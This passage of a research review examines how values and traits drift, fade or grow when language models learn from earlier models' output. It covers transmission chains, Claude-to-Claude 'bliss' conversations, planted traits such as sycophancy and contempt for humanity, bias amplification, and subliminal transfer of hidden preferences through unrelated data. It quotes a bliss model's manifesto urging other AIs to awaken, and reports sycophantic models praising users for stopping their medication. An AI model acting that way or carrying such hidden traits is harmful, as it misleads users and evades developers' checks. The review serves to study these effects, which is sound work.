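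Andres Karjus and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2020. They agreed that drift seemed to play a considerable part, but found that the result for an individual verb could depend on how researchers divided the texts into periods. Short periods give many data points but few uses of a rare verb in each, whereas forty-year periods would give more accurate shares but only five data points in two centuries. Even if all 36 verbs were purely drifting, a test at the usual 5% threshold would reject drift for about two of them by chance.

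Counting the other thirty verbs as cases of drift would also be a mistake. A weak pull can be undetectable over two centuries, and a form that has already reached its attractor moves up and down with an average step of zero, just like a drifting one. A drifting form would eventually wander away, while one at an attractor tends to return after each departure, but seeing this difference takes a long record or several independent ones.

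### Chains of people

Laboratory chains let researchers choose the starting point and repeat the process. Chazelle and Wang describe an example from 1932 in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed someone a picture of an owl and asked for a drawing from memory. He showed that drawing to the next person, and so on. After twenty people, the owl had become a cat. Chazelle and Wang treat this as evidence of a hidden bias toward cats, but one chain can't establish that, because drift could also have produced a cat. If it did, another chain might have ended with a different animal.

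*Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) reports a more systematic test. Each participant learned how one quantity depends on another, and their answers became the material for the next participant. The chains converged on the learners' own biases, as the theory predicts. Chazelle and Wang describe a chain of this type in which the first person saw 20 points scattered around a falling line. After nine rounds the points lay around a rising line, and chains that began with random points ended the same way. Drift wouldn't erase the effect of the starting point so consistently.

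According to Chazelle and Wang, the result depends on using a new person each time, because one person playing every role would remember the earlier rounds. For AI models, using a new person each time resembles restarting training for each generation, while using the same person resembles continuing to train one model.

Reali and Griffiths used chains of learners to study how people learn two competing words for the same object. A single generation of learners showed no clear bias and roughly reproduced the proportions they had seen. After a few generations, however, one word usually dominated. Reali and Griffiths concluded that people have a weak bias toward regularity and that transmission makes its effect strong.

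Drift complicates this conclusion, because it also makes one word dominate. A chain of perfect copiers with ten examples each would lose half its diversity in about seven generations. A Beta prior that favours regularity has a small M, such as Beta(0.1, 0.1). In the formula above, this prior moves the learner's average estimate slightly toward an even split, so the regularity comes from sampling noise. The same equation can therefore describe both "a weak bias toward regularity" and "almost neutral copying with occasional innovation". Larger samples might distinguish this process from an active preference for the leading word, since they would reduce sampling noise but not the preference.

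Zhu and Griffiths ran similar chains on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024).

### Bloodletting

European doctors drew blood to treat illness for centuries, mostly without benefit to the patient. In 2015, Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier asked whether the practice survived because of the prestige of ancient physicians or because people find the idea appealing. They searched anthropological records and found that many unrelated cultures practiced bloodletting, for different complaints and in different ways. Neither the prestige of Western medicine nor the treatment's effectiveness can explain that.

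They then had Americans, whose culture no longer practises bloodletting, pass stories along in chains. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common treatments. Another experiment began with a story about an accidental cut, which in some chains became a story about deliberate bloodletting. This is transformation in Sperber's sense, because bloodletting appeared in the story without anyone having passed it on.

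The two kinds of evidence compensate for each other's weaknesses. The historical record covers real practices with many starting points, but it can't control for contact between cultures. The chains can, although passing on a story in a laboratory is very different from passing on a medical tradition. Together they make a fairly good case for an attractor, but not for any particular explanation of its appeal. They also don't rule out that prestige affected how long Europeans kept the practice.

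### When lineages are related

Counting the cultures that share a trait helps distinguish attraction from drift only if the cultures are reasonably independent. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (Blythe, 2015) discusses the order of subject, verb and object. Six orders are possible, yet about 90% of languages in a large database put the subject first. Subject-first orders might be more stable, like attractors, or many of today's languages might have inherited them from a few common ancestors.

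Linguists try to separate these explanations by reconstructing the family tree of languages and estimating how often each feature changed along its branches. Subject-object-verb order accounts for 48% of languages and subject-verb-object for 41%. Blythe reports that, in one such study, the rates of change between the two orders were indistinguishable, so the difference in frequency does not show that the first is more stable. A second study looked at features that tend to occur together, such as the positions of adjectives and of words like "this", and found that most links between changes in such features appeared in only one language family. Counting languages would have made those links look much more general.

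AI models have family trees too, since several can learn from the same teacher. Researchers could reconstruct these trees where developers publish which model supplied each training set. They could also train new lineages from separately built base models, with some starting out candid and others tactful.

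## Chains of unchanged models: what happens to text passed along

In the telephone game, each player whispers a message to the next, and the message has often changed by the time the last player announces it. Researchers can run a similar chain with a language model by using each output as the next input. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so these steps aren't generations in the sense defined earlier. But the chains take little compute, so researchers can run many of them from many starting points, which is seldom possible when studying the history of human culture.

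In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each with six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Mistral's Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. In each chain, the model either rephrased the text it received without changing the meaning, wrote something new inspired by it, or continued it. For every combination of model and task, they started five chains from each of 20 human-written texts (five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments).

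One of the comments is an angry message to someone who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam, and it ends by calling him an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it fifty times, the writer still ended the friendship but now complained of a lack of empathy. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, fifty rounds produced a reflection on authentic relationships, and when the task was to continue it, they produced a tribute to a dead friend.

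Software scored every text on four properties. Toxicity is the estimated probability that the text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how positive or negative the words are emotionally. Difficulty is roughly the years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters. All four describe texts, so they are at best indirect evidence of a model's values.

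### Position and strength

For each combination of model, task and property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line,

final value = I + s × initial value.

If the same line applied to every further run of 50 steps, the value would settle at I/(1 − s), provided s lies between −1 and 1. They call this point the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. This is the formula for linear attraction, with the whole 50-step chain counted as one step. A strength of 90% over 50 steps therefore means a pull of only about 4.5% per step, if the pull is constant.

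The slope s was in the required range for all 72 combinations, so the initial differences between texts did not grow overall in any of them. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and soon fell to nearly zero. On the scale from 0 to 1, its attractors were stronger than those for positivity by 0.13 to 0.36 and those for length by 0.24 to 0.47 (95% intervals).

Attraction was stronger in more open-ended tasks. Its strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher for continuing a text than for rephrasing it, with taking inspiration in between. These tasks differ in several ways, so Perez and colleagues also asked the smaller Llama model for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". The more freedom the instruction gave, the stronger the attraction, except for length. A higher temperature also strengthened attraction when the model rephrased or took inspiration, but not when it continued the text, perhaps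 because that task already allowed so much freedom.

The positions differed between models, most clearly for positivity, where the smaller Llama model settled lower than four of the other five. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and Mixtral to lengthen them. The formal comparison of positions is uninformative for difficulty and length, because its 95% intervals are about as wide as its prior assumptions alone would produce. Under those assumptions, a typical difference was one unit, which for length is a single character.

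A model's first answer can also poorly predict the rest of the chain. For one starting text, Mistral-7B's version was less toxic than the smaller Llama model's after the first step, but much more toxic after nine steps.

Perez and colleagues compared the base versions of Mixtral and the larger Llama model with their instruction-tuned versions to see what fine-tuning changes. Tuning moved the length attractor down and the difficulty attractor up, and barely moved those for toxicity and positivity. It strengthened the attraction for toxicity and weakened it for difficulty. They suggest that tuning strengthens attraction where people's preferences are strong and uniform. This is a guess, since they compared only two pairs of models on four properties, but it fits the mathematics of filters, in which a mixture can persist when choosers disagree.

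### Can a slope below one arise without a pull?

Under neutral drift alone, the expected final value equals the initial value, so the slope is one. The slopes below one are therefore evidence against the simplest kind of drift, but they don't show that anything keeps pulling the texts toward a particular point.

Random variation in wording could also look like an attractor. Suppose the true positivity of the source texts has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the choice of words adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.25. Part of an extreme score would then come from the wording. A rephrasing that kept the true positivity but drew fresh words would give a slope of 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.25²), or 0.8. The method would estimate an attractor strength of 20%, even though the change happens only at the first rephrasing.

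The method can also report an attractor when a model's output simply doesn't depend on its input. If a model ignored its input and wrote texts whose positivity was equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, the slope would be zero, and the method would report an attractor at 0 with the maximum strength, even though the texts don't cluster around any value. The continuation task partly has this problem, because each model passes on only its own continuation, so the original text is usually gone after the first step.

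We therefore need to look at the spread of final values as well as the slope. For toxicity, the final values form a narrow peak near zero, which is good evidence of a common end point. For positivity, chains of both Llama models ended in two separate clusters. If 60% of chains ended at 0.9 and 40% at −0.9 regardless of where they started, the fitted attractor would be at 0.18, even though no chain ended near that value.

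A chain can also settle into a cycle instead of a single end point. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which repeated paraphrasing ended up alternating between two versions. Comparing step 0 with step 50 can't detect such a cycle. The straight line also fails to capture sudden jumps. In one chain, Mistral-7B went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step. Perez and colleagues removed such hashtags before the main analysis.

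They checked their method by estimating each attractor from the first ten steps and comparing it with the texts at step 50. The texts had shifted from their initial values toward the predicted positions. This makes a lasting pull more plausible, but they judged the match by eye and compared step 50 with the start of the chain rather than with step ten. If most of the movement was over by step ten, predicting no further change would have been about as accurate.

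A numerical version would be stricter. If the pull is constant, a slope of 0.8 over ten steps should become 0.8^5, or 0.33, over fifty, but if the cause was accidental wording, it should stay at 0.8. Perez and colleagues provide some evidence by testing whether the scores after the first step and after later steps could come from the same distribution. In most cases this became steadily less plausible along the chain, though less often for rephrasing. So at least in the open-ended tasks, one-off noise can't fully explain the change.

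### Human-like leanings

Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had already run chains with an unchanged model in their 2023 paper, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. According to Perez and colleagues, the model favoured much the same material as people do, including gender stereotypes, threats, and social and negative information.

In the later chains, texts that models wrote by taking inspiration from a text or continuing it settled at a more positive tone than rephrased ones, by roughly 0.1 to 0.45 on the scale from −1 to 1. This can be consistent with the finding about negative information, since a model may keep the bad news in a story while telling it more cheerfully. Perez and colleagues also cite a study by Chuang and colleagues in which models had a strong bias toward factual information, stronger than people's, so models' leanings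 are only partly human-like.

Zhu and Griffiths used chains to measure GPT-4's prior, the probabilities it assigns to answers before it receives any evidence. In one task, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his age at death. A program then picked a random age between 1 and that prediction, which became the man's current age in the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. If GPT-4 samples its answers from the posterior, like the Bayesian learners described earlier, the final predictions are draws from its prior.

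For lifespans, film earnings, baking times and other everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common final answers matched those from earlier chains of people. Its answers about how long pharaohs reigned were more accurate than people's. The chains also produced forecasts that GPT-4 tends to avoid giving when asked directly, including a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI. But all the chains about future events began from the same maximum year, 2200, so they don't show whether a different start would have led to the same answer.

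A better test is whether the recovered prior predicts judgements made outside the chain. Zhu and Griffiths tried this with questions about how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. For switching on, predictions from the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's separate answers, compared with 0.85 for predictions that treated every strength as equally likely. For switching off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the typical error was slightly larger with the recovered prior. The prior seems real, but using it improves predictions little over treating every strength as equally likely.

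Their coin-flip task has a different problem. GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated how many heads would come up in the next hundred, and its estimate set the odds for the next ten flips. Most chains drifted toward all heads or all tails, which Zhu and Griffiths interpret as GPT-4's prior. A program that merely repeated the proportion of heads it saw would drift in a similar way, since with ten flips per step it loses 72% of its diversity in 12 steps. They also report that these chains converged after one step, yet describe a distribution that kept spreading. The convergence test they describe mainly detects an overall rise or fall in the values, so it would miss a spread in both directions.

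### Two Claudes in conversation

A conversation between two copies of a model is also a chain without training, except that each copy sees the whole exchange so far. In the system card (release report) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic described what happens when two Claude models talk freely. The two copies begin with philosophy, move on to thanking each other profusely, and end in near-silence. Anthropic called this end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Ko and Geiping put the share of conversations that go this way at over 90%. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, gives an example in which the messages shrink to "Namaste", emoji and stage directions such as "[Perfect stillness]".

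Drift would have taken different conversations to different subjects, so it doesn't explain why they regularly end in the same place. Ko and Geiping cite the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that each copy slightly intensifies the other's positive tone. If every message were 5% more effusive than the last, the sixtieth would be almost 18 times as effusive as the first. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer also describes a feedback loop. Another explanation, which Ko and Geiping connect with work by Lu and colleagues, is that the model falls back on whatever character its training reinforced most when it has no human partner.

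Or Claude might like the state and steer toward it. Its descriptions of the state as joyful are weak evidence for this, because it would probably describe many pleasant conversations that way without steering toward them.

Ko and Geiping had pairs of copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial proposals for 20 turns each, using models from several companies. When they assigned no sides, each model settled at its own typical level of support on a five-point scale. Grok 4.1 stayed fairly supportive and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint, but neither became steadily more extreme, as we would expect if copies amplified every tendency. Copies therefore probably don't amplify tendencies in general, though they may still amplify warmth.

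They also found that each model's discussions ended in a characteristic region of a space that represents the content and style of text. Their separation score compares the squared distance to the nearest other model's end points with the model's own spread, and they treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance includes the spread of both models, so the score exceeds 1 whenever end points vary at all. Two models with identical distributions would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. Better evidence comes from the repeated runs of selected models, which returned to similar regions, and from discussions without assigned sides, which separated in much the same way.

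When different models talked to each other, Claude Haiku moved an average of 27% of the way toward its partner's usual end point, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Claude Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku habitually does.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the spiritual bliss pattern in seven models. Each model held five conversations of 60 messages with a copy of itself, opening with "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B settled into the pattern within the first half of the conversation. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. So the pattern also occurs in models from developers other than Anthropic, and it can vary between Claude models of the same series.

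The counts depend on a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which assigned each stretch of conversation to one of six phases leading up to bliss. Because the phases were built around bliss, the judge may have identified it too readily. Every conversation also had the same opening, so we don't know from this study whether other openings would lead to bliss. Ko and Geiping mention work by Bricknell in which DeepSeek-V3 had several distinct end points, and the input conversation predicted which one it reached.

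### What a successor would receive

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave six of the models questionnaires with the finished conversation still in view. The models then described the world as better and safer than before, and agreed more often that morality is relative and that nature is conscious. They also gave safe answers to dangerous requests more often where there was room for improvement, though for one model a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect. The weights did not change, so the models would return to their old answers if the conversation were deleted. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model to keep the state it reaches after such a conversation, which would be a different experiment because it would change the weights.

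These chains reveal leanings too slight to notice in one answer, and they can predict what happens to text that unchanged models rewrite repeatedly, as may happen on the web. But a successor usually learns from thousands of separate answers, most of them only one step away from a prompt. In the earlier formula, a prior worth ten examples moves the learner 91% of the way to the attractor when it learns from a single example, but only 0.1% of the way when it learns from 10,000. An attractor that dominates a telephone game could therefore have almost no noticeable effect in retraining. A developer's filter could also remove the blissful conversations from the training data or increase their share.

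Training can also move the attractor. Perez and colleagues saw this when they compared base models with tuned versions of the same models, so an attractor position measured for one set of weights may not apply to the next.

The text also doesn't determine what a model learns from it. A model trained on thousands of letters like GPT-3.5's final rephrasing of the angry comment might become more courteous, or quicker to advise people to end a friendship. Only retraining can show which, and researchers have tried it with several traits, including a version of "bliss".

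## Retraining on a predecessor's output: does a value persist, fade or grow?

Roe and colleagues planted seven traits in ordinary language models and trained successors on those models' output to find out whether a trait grows when models learn from one another. The "bliss" trait is a mystical, effusive tone. A model with this trait might tell a user who feels invisible that "the Spiral sees all". The other traits are superstitious optimism (labelled "lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and "misalignment", which they planted with examples of reckless financial advice.

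The researchers instilled each trait by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples that another model had written. The fine-tuned model then wrote the training data for its successor, which wrote the data for the next, and so on. In each generation, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait, such as how to make friends or when to give up.

### Copying answers and documents

In the first training method, each successor started from the original model and learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. Bliss stayed at roughly the same level when each generation learned from 250 or 1,000 answers, and in some runs it lasted for at least 20 generations. With fewer answers, traits often faded toward the original model's level.

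Drift doesn't explain the fading, because it wouldn't change the average. A pull toward the learner's prior explains both the fading and why larger samples reduce it. If the prior counted as much as ten examples, as in the earlier illustration, 6% of the planted trait's initial distance from the prior would remain after ten generations of 30 answers each. With 250 answers per generation, 68% would remain, and with 1,000, 91%.

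The lucky trait grew in a few runs. In one setting, it grew strongly with 24 starter examples when each generation learned from 30 or 40 answers. With 26, the score fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Roe and colleagues take this as a sign that growth is very sensitive to the amount of data. But when they repeated runs that had shown growth, using the same starter models and new random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in sampling and training), the trait grew in none of 20 attempts. The two extra examples therefore probably made little difference, and the original growth was probably due to chance.

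The second method used documents instead of chat answers. The researchers gave each model a neutral opening, such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and let it write freely. They tested three traits on four models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). One bliss model produced a manifesto asking readers to share it so that other AIs would awaken. Even so, only 12 of the 270 runs met the criterion for amplification: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment.

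Drift alone could produce that much growth. Suppose half of a model's documents show a trait, and each successor learns from 30 documents and copies their proportions exactly. After four generations, the share would typically move up or down by about 18 percentage points, and about one lineage in five would rise by at least 15 points. In the observed runs, the rate was only 4%. The comparison is rough, since many runs used larger samples and the scores measure degrees of a trait, but it shows that a few runs can rise without any bias toward the trait.

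### Repeating the runs that grew

Roe and colleagues repeated some of the chat runs that had shown growth, ten times for each setting. When they kept the original starter model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. Hopelessness grew in 36 of its 60 repeats, while the other traits together grew in 7 of 110. For most traits, chance looks like the main cause of the original growth, particularly since the researchers chose these settings because they had already produced it.

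Hopelessness needs another explanation, because chance alone would seldom produce the same result in 60% of attempts. Its scores tended either to rise sharply to between 83 and 99 or to fall to the original model's level, below 5. This pattern resembles two attractors, with the starter model's state influencing which one a lineage reaches. Few settings were repeated often enough to locate a boundary between the two.

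When the researchers also retrained the starter model with a new random seed, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 repeats. They attribute much of this to the retrained starter model often failing to acquire the trait at all, which left nothing to amplify. Small differences in training could have this effect because the starter model's score rose so steeply with the number of examples. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised the score from just over 5 to over 40. The low count therefore reflects in large part how hard it was to plant a trait with so few examples, and is weaker evidence about whether a trait, once planted, grows by accident.

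### Why continued preference training differs

The third method was preference training with DPO. The latest model's answers always counted as better than the original model's, as if users always preferred the newest version. When each generation continued from its predecessor's weights, the lucky trait grew in every run that used at least 80 pairs of answers per round. Bliss also grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. The first lucky and bliss models scored about the same as the original, so the growth began from a difference too small for the test to detect.

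When each generation restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. A simplified calculation shows why. Let G_j be the difference between model j and the original model in the log odds of showing the trait. Suppose one round of DPO changes the log odds by g times the difference between the model that wrote the preferred answers and the one that wrote the rejected answers. Under continued training, the predecessor's difference is already in the weights and the new round adds to it:

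G_j = G_(j−1) + gG_(j−1) = (1 + g)G_(j−1).

Under restarted training, only the new push remains:

G_j = gG_(j−1).

Suppose the original model shows a trait in 5% of its answers, the starter model shows it in 12.5%, and g is 0.5. Continued training raises the share to 19%, 33%, 60% and 89% over the next four generations. Restarted training lowers it to 8%, then 6.3%, then 5.6%.

Restarting prevents growth only while g is below 1. If DPO reached its mathematical optimum on unlimited data, g would equal 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting weights. Roe and colleagues used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4, so g would be at least 2.5 at the optimum. But in most runs they made one pass over 160 pairs or fewer, which probably left g far lower. A trait grew under restarted training in their one exception, which used a constant learning rate and a larger dataset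 per round, but it stopped growing after the second generation. Higher learning rates mostly made the models incoherent. Their advice to restart between rounds is sensible, but it may not be enough for a developer who trains much harder on preferences.

Continuing from the predecessor's weights doesn't cause growth by itself either, as the table shows.

| Training method | Restarted from the original model | Continued from the predecessor |
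|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Traits mostly faded or persisted | For hopelessness, the same split between growth and collapse as with restarts |
| Imitating documents | 12 of 270 runs grew | No clear growth |
| DPO, with the latest model's answers preferred | Growth in one setting, which soon stopped | Reliable growth for several traits |

Imitation trains a model to give answers it already tends to give, so it doesn't strengthen the trait in a continued lineage. DPO does strengthen it, by contrasting those answers with ones that show the trait more weakly. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back instead of the original. In the calculation above, this version would add progressively smaller amounts, and with g at 0.5 the difference would level off at twice its initial size.

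Reliable growth in one direction is characteristic of directed selection. Here the researchers set the direction by always preferring the latest model, whereas the theory of curated retraining usually assumes a fixed reward. Real users might reject a model whose optimism became tiresome. Roe and colleagues think sycophancy is more likely than optimism to grow, since users may consistently reward agreement.

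### The cost in coherence

As a value grew, the answers often became incoherent. The lucky chat model that scored close to the maximum was mostly repeating emoji, and the most hopeless models repeated phrases such as "I'm sorry" in a loop. This hardly seems like a stronger value, since these models had largely stopped giving advice. Roe and colleagues see the loss of coherence as a natural safeguard, presumably because developers would notice it and stop.

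The safeguard doesn't cover every case. Chat models that became more sycophantic remained fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery. Under continued DPO, coherence scores stayed fairly high as traits grew, although sentences were much shorter by the fourth generation. The average number of plausible next tokens rose at first and dropped sharply only in the three lucky runs that became incoherent. A trait can therefore grow without the model's wording becoming more uniform.

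### Political leanings

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found that a political leaning grew without any preference training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, one third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. That model wrote a synthetic version of every article. They trained the next model on those versions and continued the process for ten generations. For each version, the model read the headline or a 64-token block of the real article, wrote the next 64 tokens, then moved on to the next real block. A separate classifier labelled the results as left, centre or right.

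Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles already leaned right, 47.9% were centrist and about 5% leaned left. Fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. That share then rose to 67.6% by the sixth synthetic generation and levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at around 35%, so left-leaning ones must have almost disappeared.

This is consistent with the fading that Roe and colleagues found. The traits they studied were foreign to the models, so a pull toward the prior weakened them. GPT-2's rightward leaning was apparently part of its prior, so the same pull would strengthen it after training on balanced data. Roe and colleagues cite a proof by Ren and colleagues (2024) that biases in a model's prior grow under repeated training.

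But a simple pull toward GPT-2's initial output would have stopped near 47%, and the share went about 20 points higher. This may be because Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which normally means always taking the most probable next token. That can turn a slight preference into a choice the model makes every time, much as Bayesian learners exaggerate their prior when they always pick the most probable rule.

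Generating the articles deterministically also removes sampling noise from them, so ordinary drift is an unlikely cause. In the published version of their paper, Wang and colleagues add simulations in which bias grows without sampling error. But they trained only six series of GPT-2 models, spread over two starting datasets and several countermeasures, so no condition can have had many repeats. The classifier was trained on human articles, and the generated text lost quality over time, so some of the shift could come from the classifier mislabelling garbled prose. However, the bias persisted when the researchers prevented most of the loss of quality, and one article about Donald Trump's immigration policy became visibly more favourable to him over the generations.

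The countermeasures had mixed results. In an early version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reported that two of them, Preservation and Accumulation, curbed the bias. In the revised version, they reported that Preservation worked after a balanced start but failed when the first model had learned only from centrist articles. If Preservation means keeping some of the original articles in each round, the failure is unsurprising, because those articles can only pull later models toward the mix of views they contain.

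Wang and colleagues also argue that different neurons drive the growing bias and the falling quality, which would suggest separate causes. They tested 9,216 neurons against each outcome at the 5% significance level. About 460 neurons would pass each test by chance alone, and two random lists of that size would share only about 23 neurons. Little overlap between the lists is therefore weak evidence of separate causes.

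Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, varied the starting point, which is a better way to look for an attractor. They mixed 2021 tweets by US senators in five proportions, from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. For each of 20 generations, they picked one of four small base models at random and trained it on a growing pool of human and generated tweets. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and had a much larger model rate the tweets from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right).

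The average leaning became weaker in model lineages that started from strongly left-wing or right-wing tweets, became stronger in those that started moderately left, and switched from right to left in those that started moderately right. A single attractor slightly to the left of neutral would produce all three outcomes. Suppose 50 is neutral, lower numbers are further left, the attractor is at 45, and each lineage covers 70% of the distance to it. Lineages that start at 20 and 80 move closer to neutral, ending at 37.5 and 55.5. One that starts at 48 moves further left, to 45.9, and one that starts at 53 crosses neutral and ends at 47.4.

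This is much better evidence of attraction than one lineage could provide. The lineages became more alike, and neutral tweets replaced extreme ones in each, while the shares of more moderate tweets stayed about the same. The cause is less clear. The four base models may share a prior that favours neutral tweets, but the researchers' text-generation settings also discarded any next token less than a fifth as probable as the most likely one, which may have removed unusual, partisan wording. Repeating the experiment without that rule would show how much of the shift towards neutral tweets came from the models themselves.

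In another experiment, Kovač and colleagues trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia text together. They tested whether features of the human text from one source predicted a loss of quality or variety in generated text of another kind. Only 3 of the 72 relationships they tested were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. They didn't test political leaning this way, but values might likewise change in one kind of writing and stay the same in another.

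### Gaps between men and women

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared restarted and continued training directly. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then generated biographies to train its successor, and the researchers repeated this for five rounds. In one version, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens. In the other, it wrote whole ones after seeing three real examples.

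To measure bias, they gave each model real biographies and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women from its accuracy on men. They then squared these differences, averaged them and took the square root to get the overall gap, which the table shows in percentage points. Before any training on biographies, the gap was 10.3.

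| Training text | Each round starts from | After first human training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | Predecessor | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Completed biographies | Predecessor | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completed biographies | Same earlier model | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
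| Whole biographies | Predecessor | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Whole biographies | Same earlier model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap was larger in every round of synthetic training than it ever was with human text, which suggests that the synthetic biographies mattered, not just the extra training. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the effect is stronger and steadier under continued training, but the table supports this only for completed biographies. With whole biographies, the final model in the continued lineage had the smaller gap, but it had also become much worse in general. Its score on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge had fallen to 24.6%, roughly what guessing would achieve, and a model that guesses would show no gap between men and women.

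Squaring the differences also makes it hard to tell a growing stereotype from random change, because random errors in either direction raise the overall gap. A random error of about 10 points in each profession's figure would alone raise a gap of 13.2 to about 16.5, close to the level in the first round.

The figures for individual professions vary widely. After the first human training, the model recognised male attorneys more often than female ones by 20.5 points. Five rounds later, that difference was about 49 or 50 points in two of the synthetic lineages, 12 in another and almost zero in the fourth. The results for nurses look more like directed change. The model initially recognised female nurses more often by about 9 points, and the difference grew to 43 and 29 in the two continued lineages but was 12 and 10 in the restarted ones. We would expect this if continued training let a bias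 accumulate, but nurses are one profession out of 28, and other professions don't show the same pattern.

Proskurina and colleagues report no repeated runs, but their description implies that continued and restarted training share the same first round, so differences after that round give a rough measure of noise. With completed biographies, the two versions did differ. For people who work as models, one lineage recognised women more often by 19 points, and the other recognised men more often by 46. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, chance can produce very large swings for a single profession. It would take several repeats of each lineage to tell which stereotypes training reliably strengthens.

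### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these experiments, the training text could openly display the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can also pass through text that seems unrelated to it, which they call subliminal learning. A teacher model with a preference, for example for a particular animal, writes data such as sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on that data acquires the preference. They didn't find this transfer between models that had started from independently chosen weights, which suggests that teacher and student need a common starting point.

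*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the basic effect in models whose weights are public. Transmission was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, which may be partly because many of the moves were illegal and added noise.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a mechanism for how a student model picks up a trait from its teacher's output. Researchers can often induce a trait by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity. On this account, the teacher's preference acts like such a vector and slightly changes everything the teacher writes, and the student learns to reproduce the vector's effect. If so, traits that respond poorly to steering should also transfer poorly. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and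 frogs did respond poorly, and students failed to pick them up. Across the traits tested, response to steering and transfer to students had a correlation of about 0.75. Part of each vector is specific to one model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

A common starting point now seems helpful for transfer but not always necessary. In experiments on base models, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between teachers and students that did not share initial weights, training text, size or architecture. Transfer between two different models could also work better in one direction than in the other. The earlier negative results may therefore reflect the particular models and data, and a developer can't assume that text from another company's model is free of hidden preferences.

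A student may not acquire exactly the trait its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 preferences for colours and found that related preferences often rose together, especially early in training. It measured changes in the probability that a student gave to each trait, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that the student would choose that colour in practice. If this happened in every generation, a lineage could gradually move from one preference to a related one.

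These experiments mostly cover a single step from teacher to student, so they can't show whether a hidden trait would fade, persist or grow over ten generations. But they do affect what counts as the sample size. If unrelated text also carries a value, a successor receives many more examples of it than a search for relevant answers would find. Drift and the pull toward the prior would then both be slower, and deleting every document that mentions the value wouldn't necessarily remove it from the lineage.

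## Retraining whole populations of models: do lineages wander or move together?

Tests of a single trait leave out most of what a model writes. The first researchers to track the full range of outputs were mainly concerned about quality. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that generative models deteriorate when each generation trains on the output of the one before, a process they called model collapse. In Gilestro's summary, rare capabilities vanish first and the lineage moves toward its most common behaviour.

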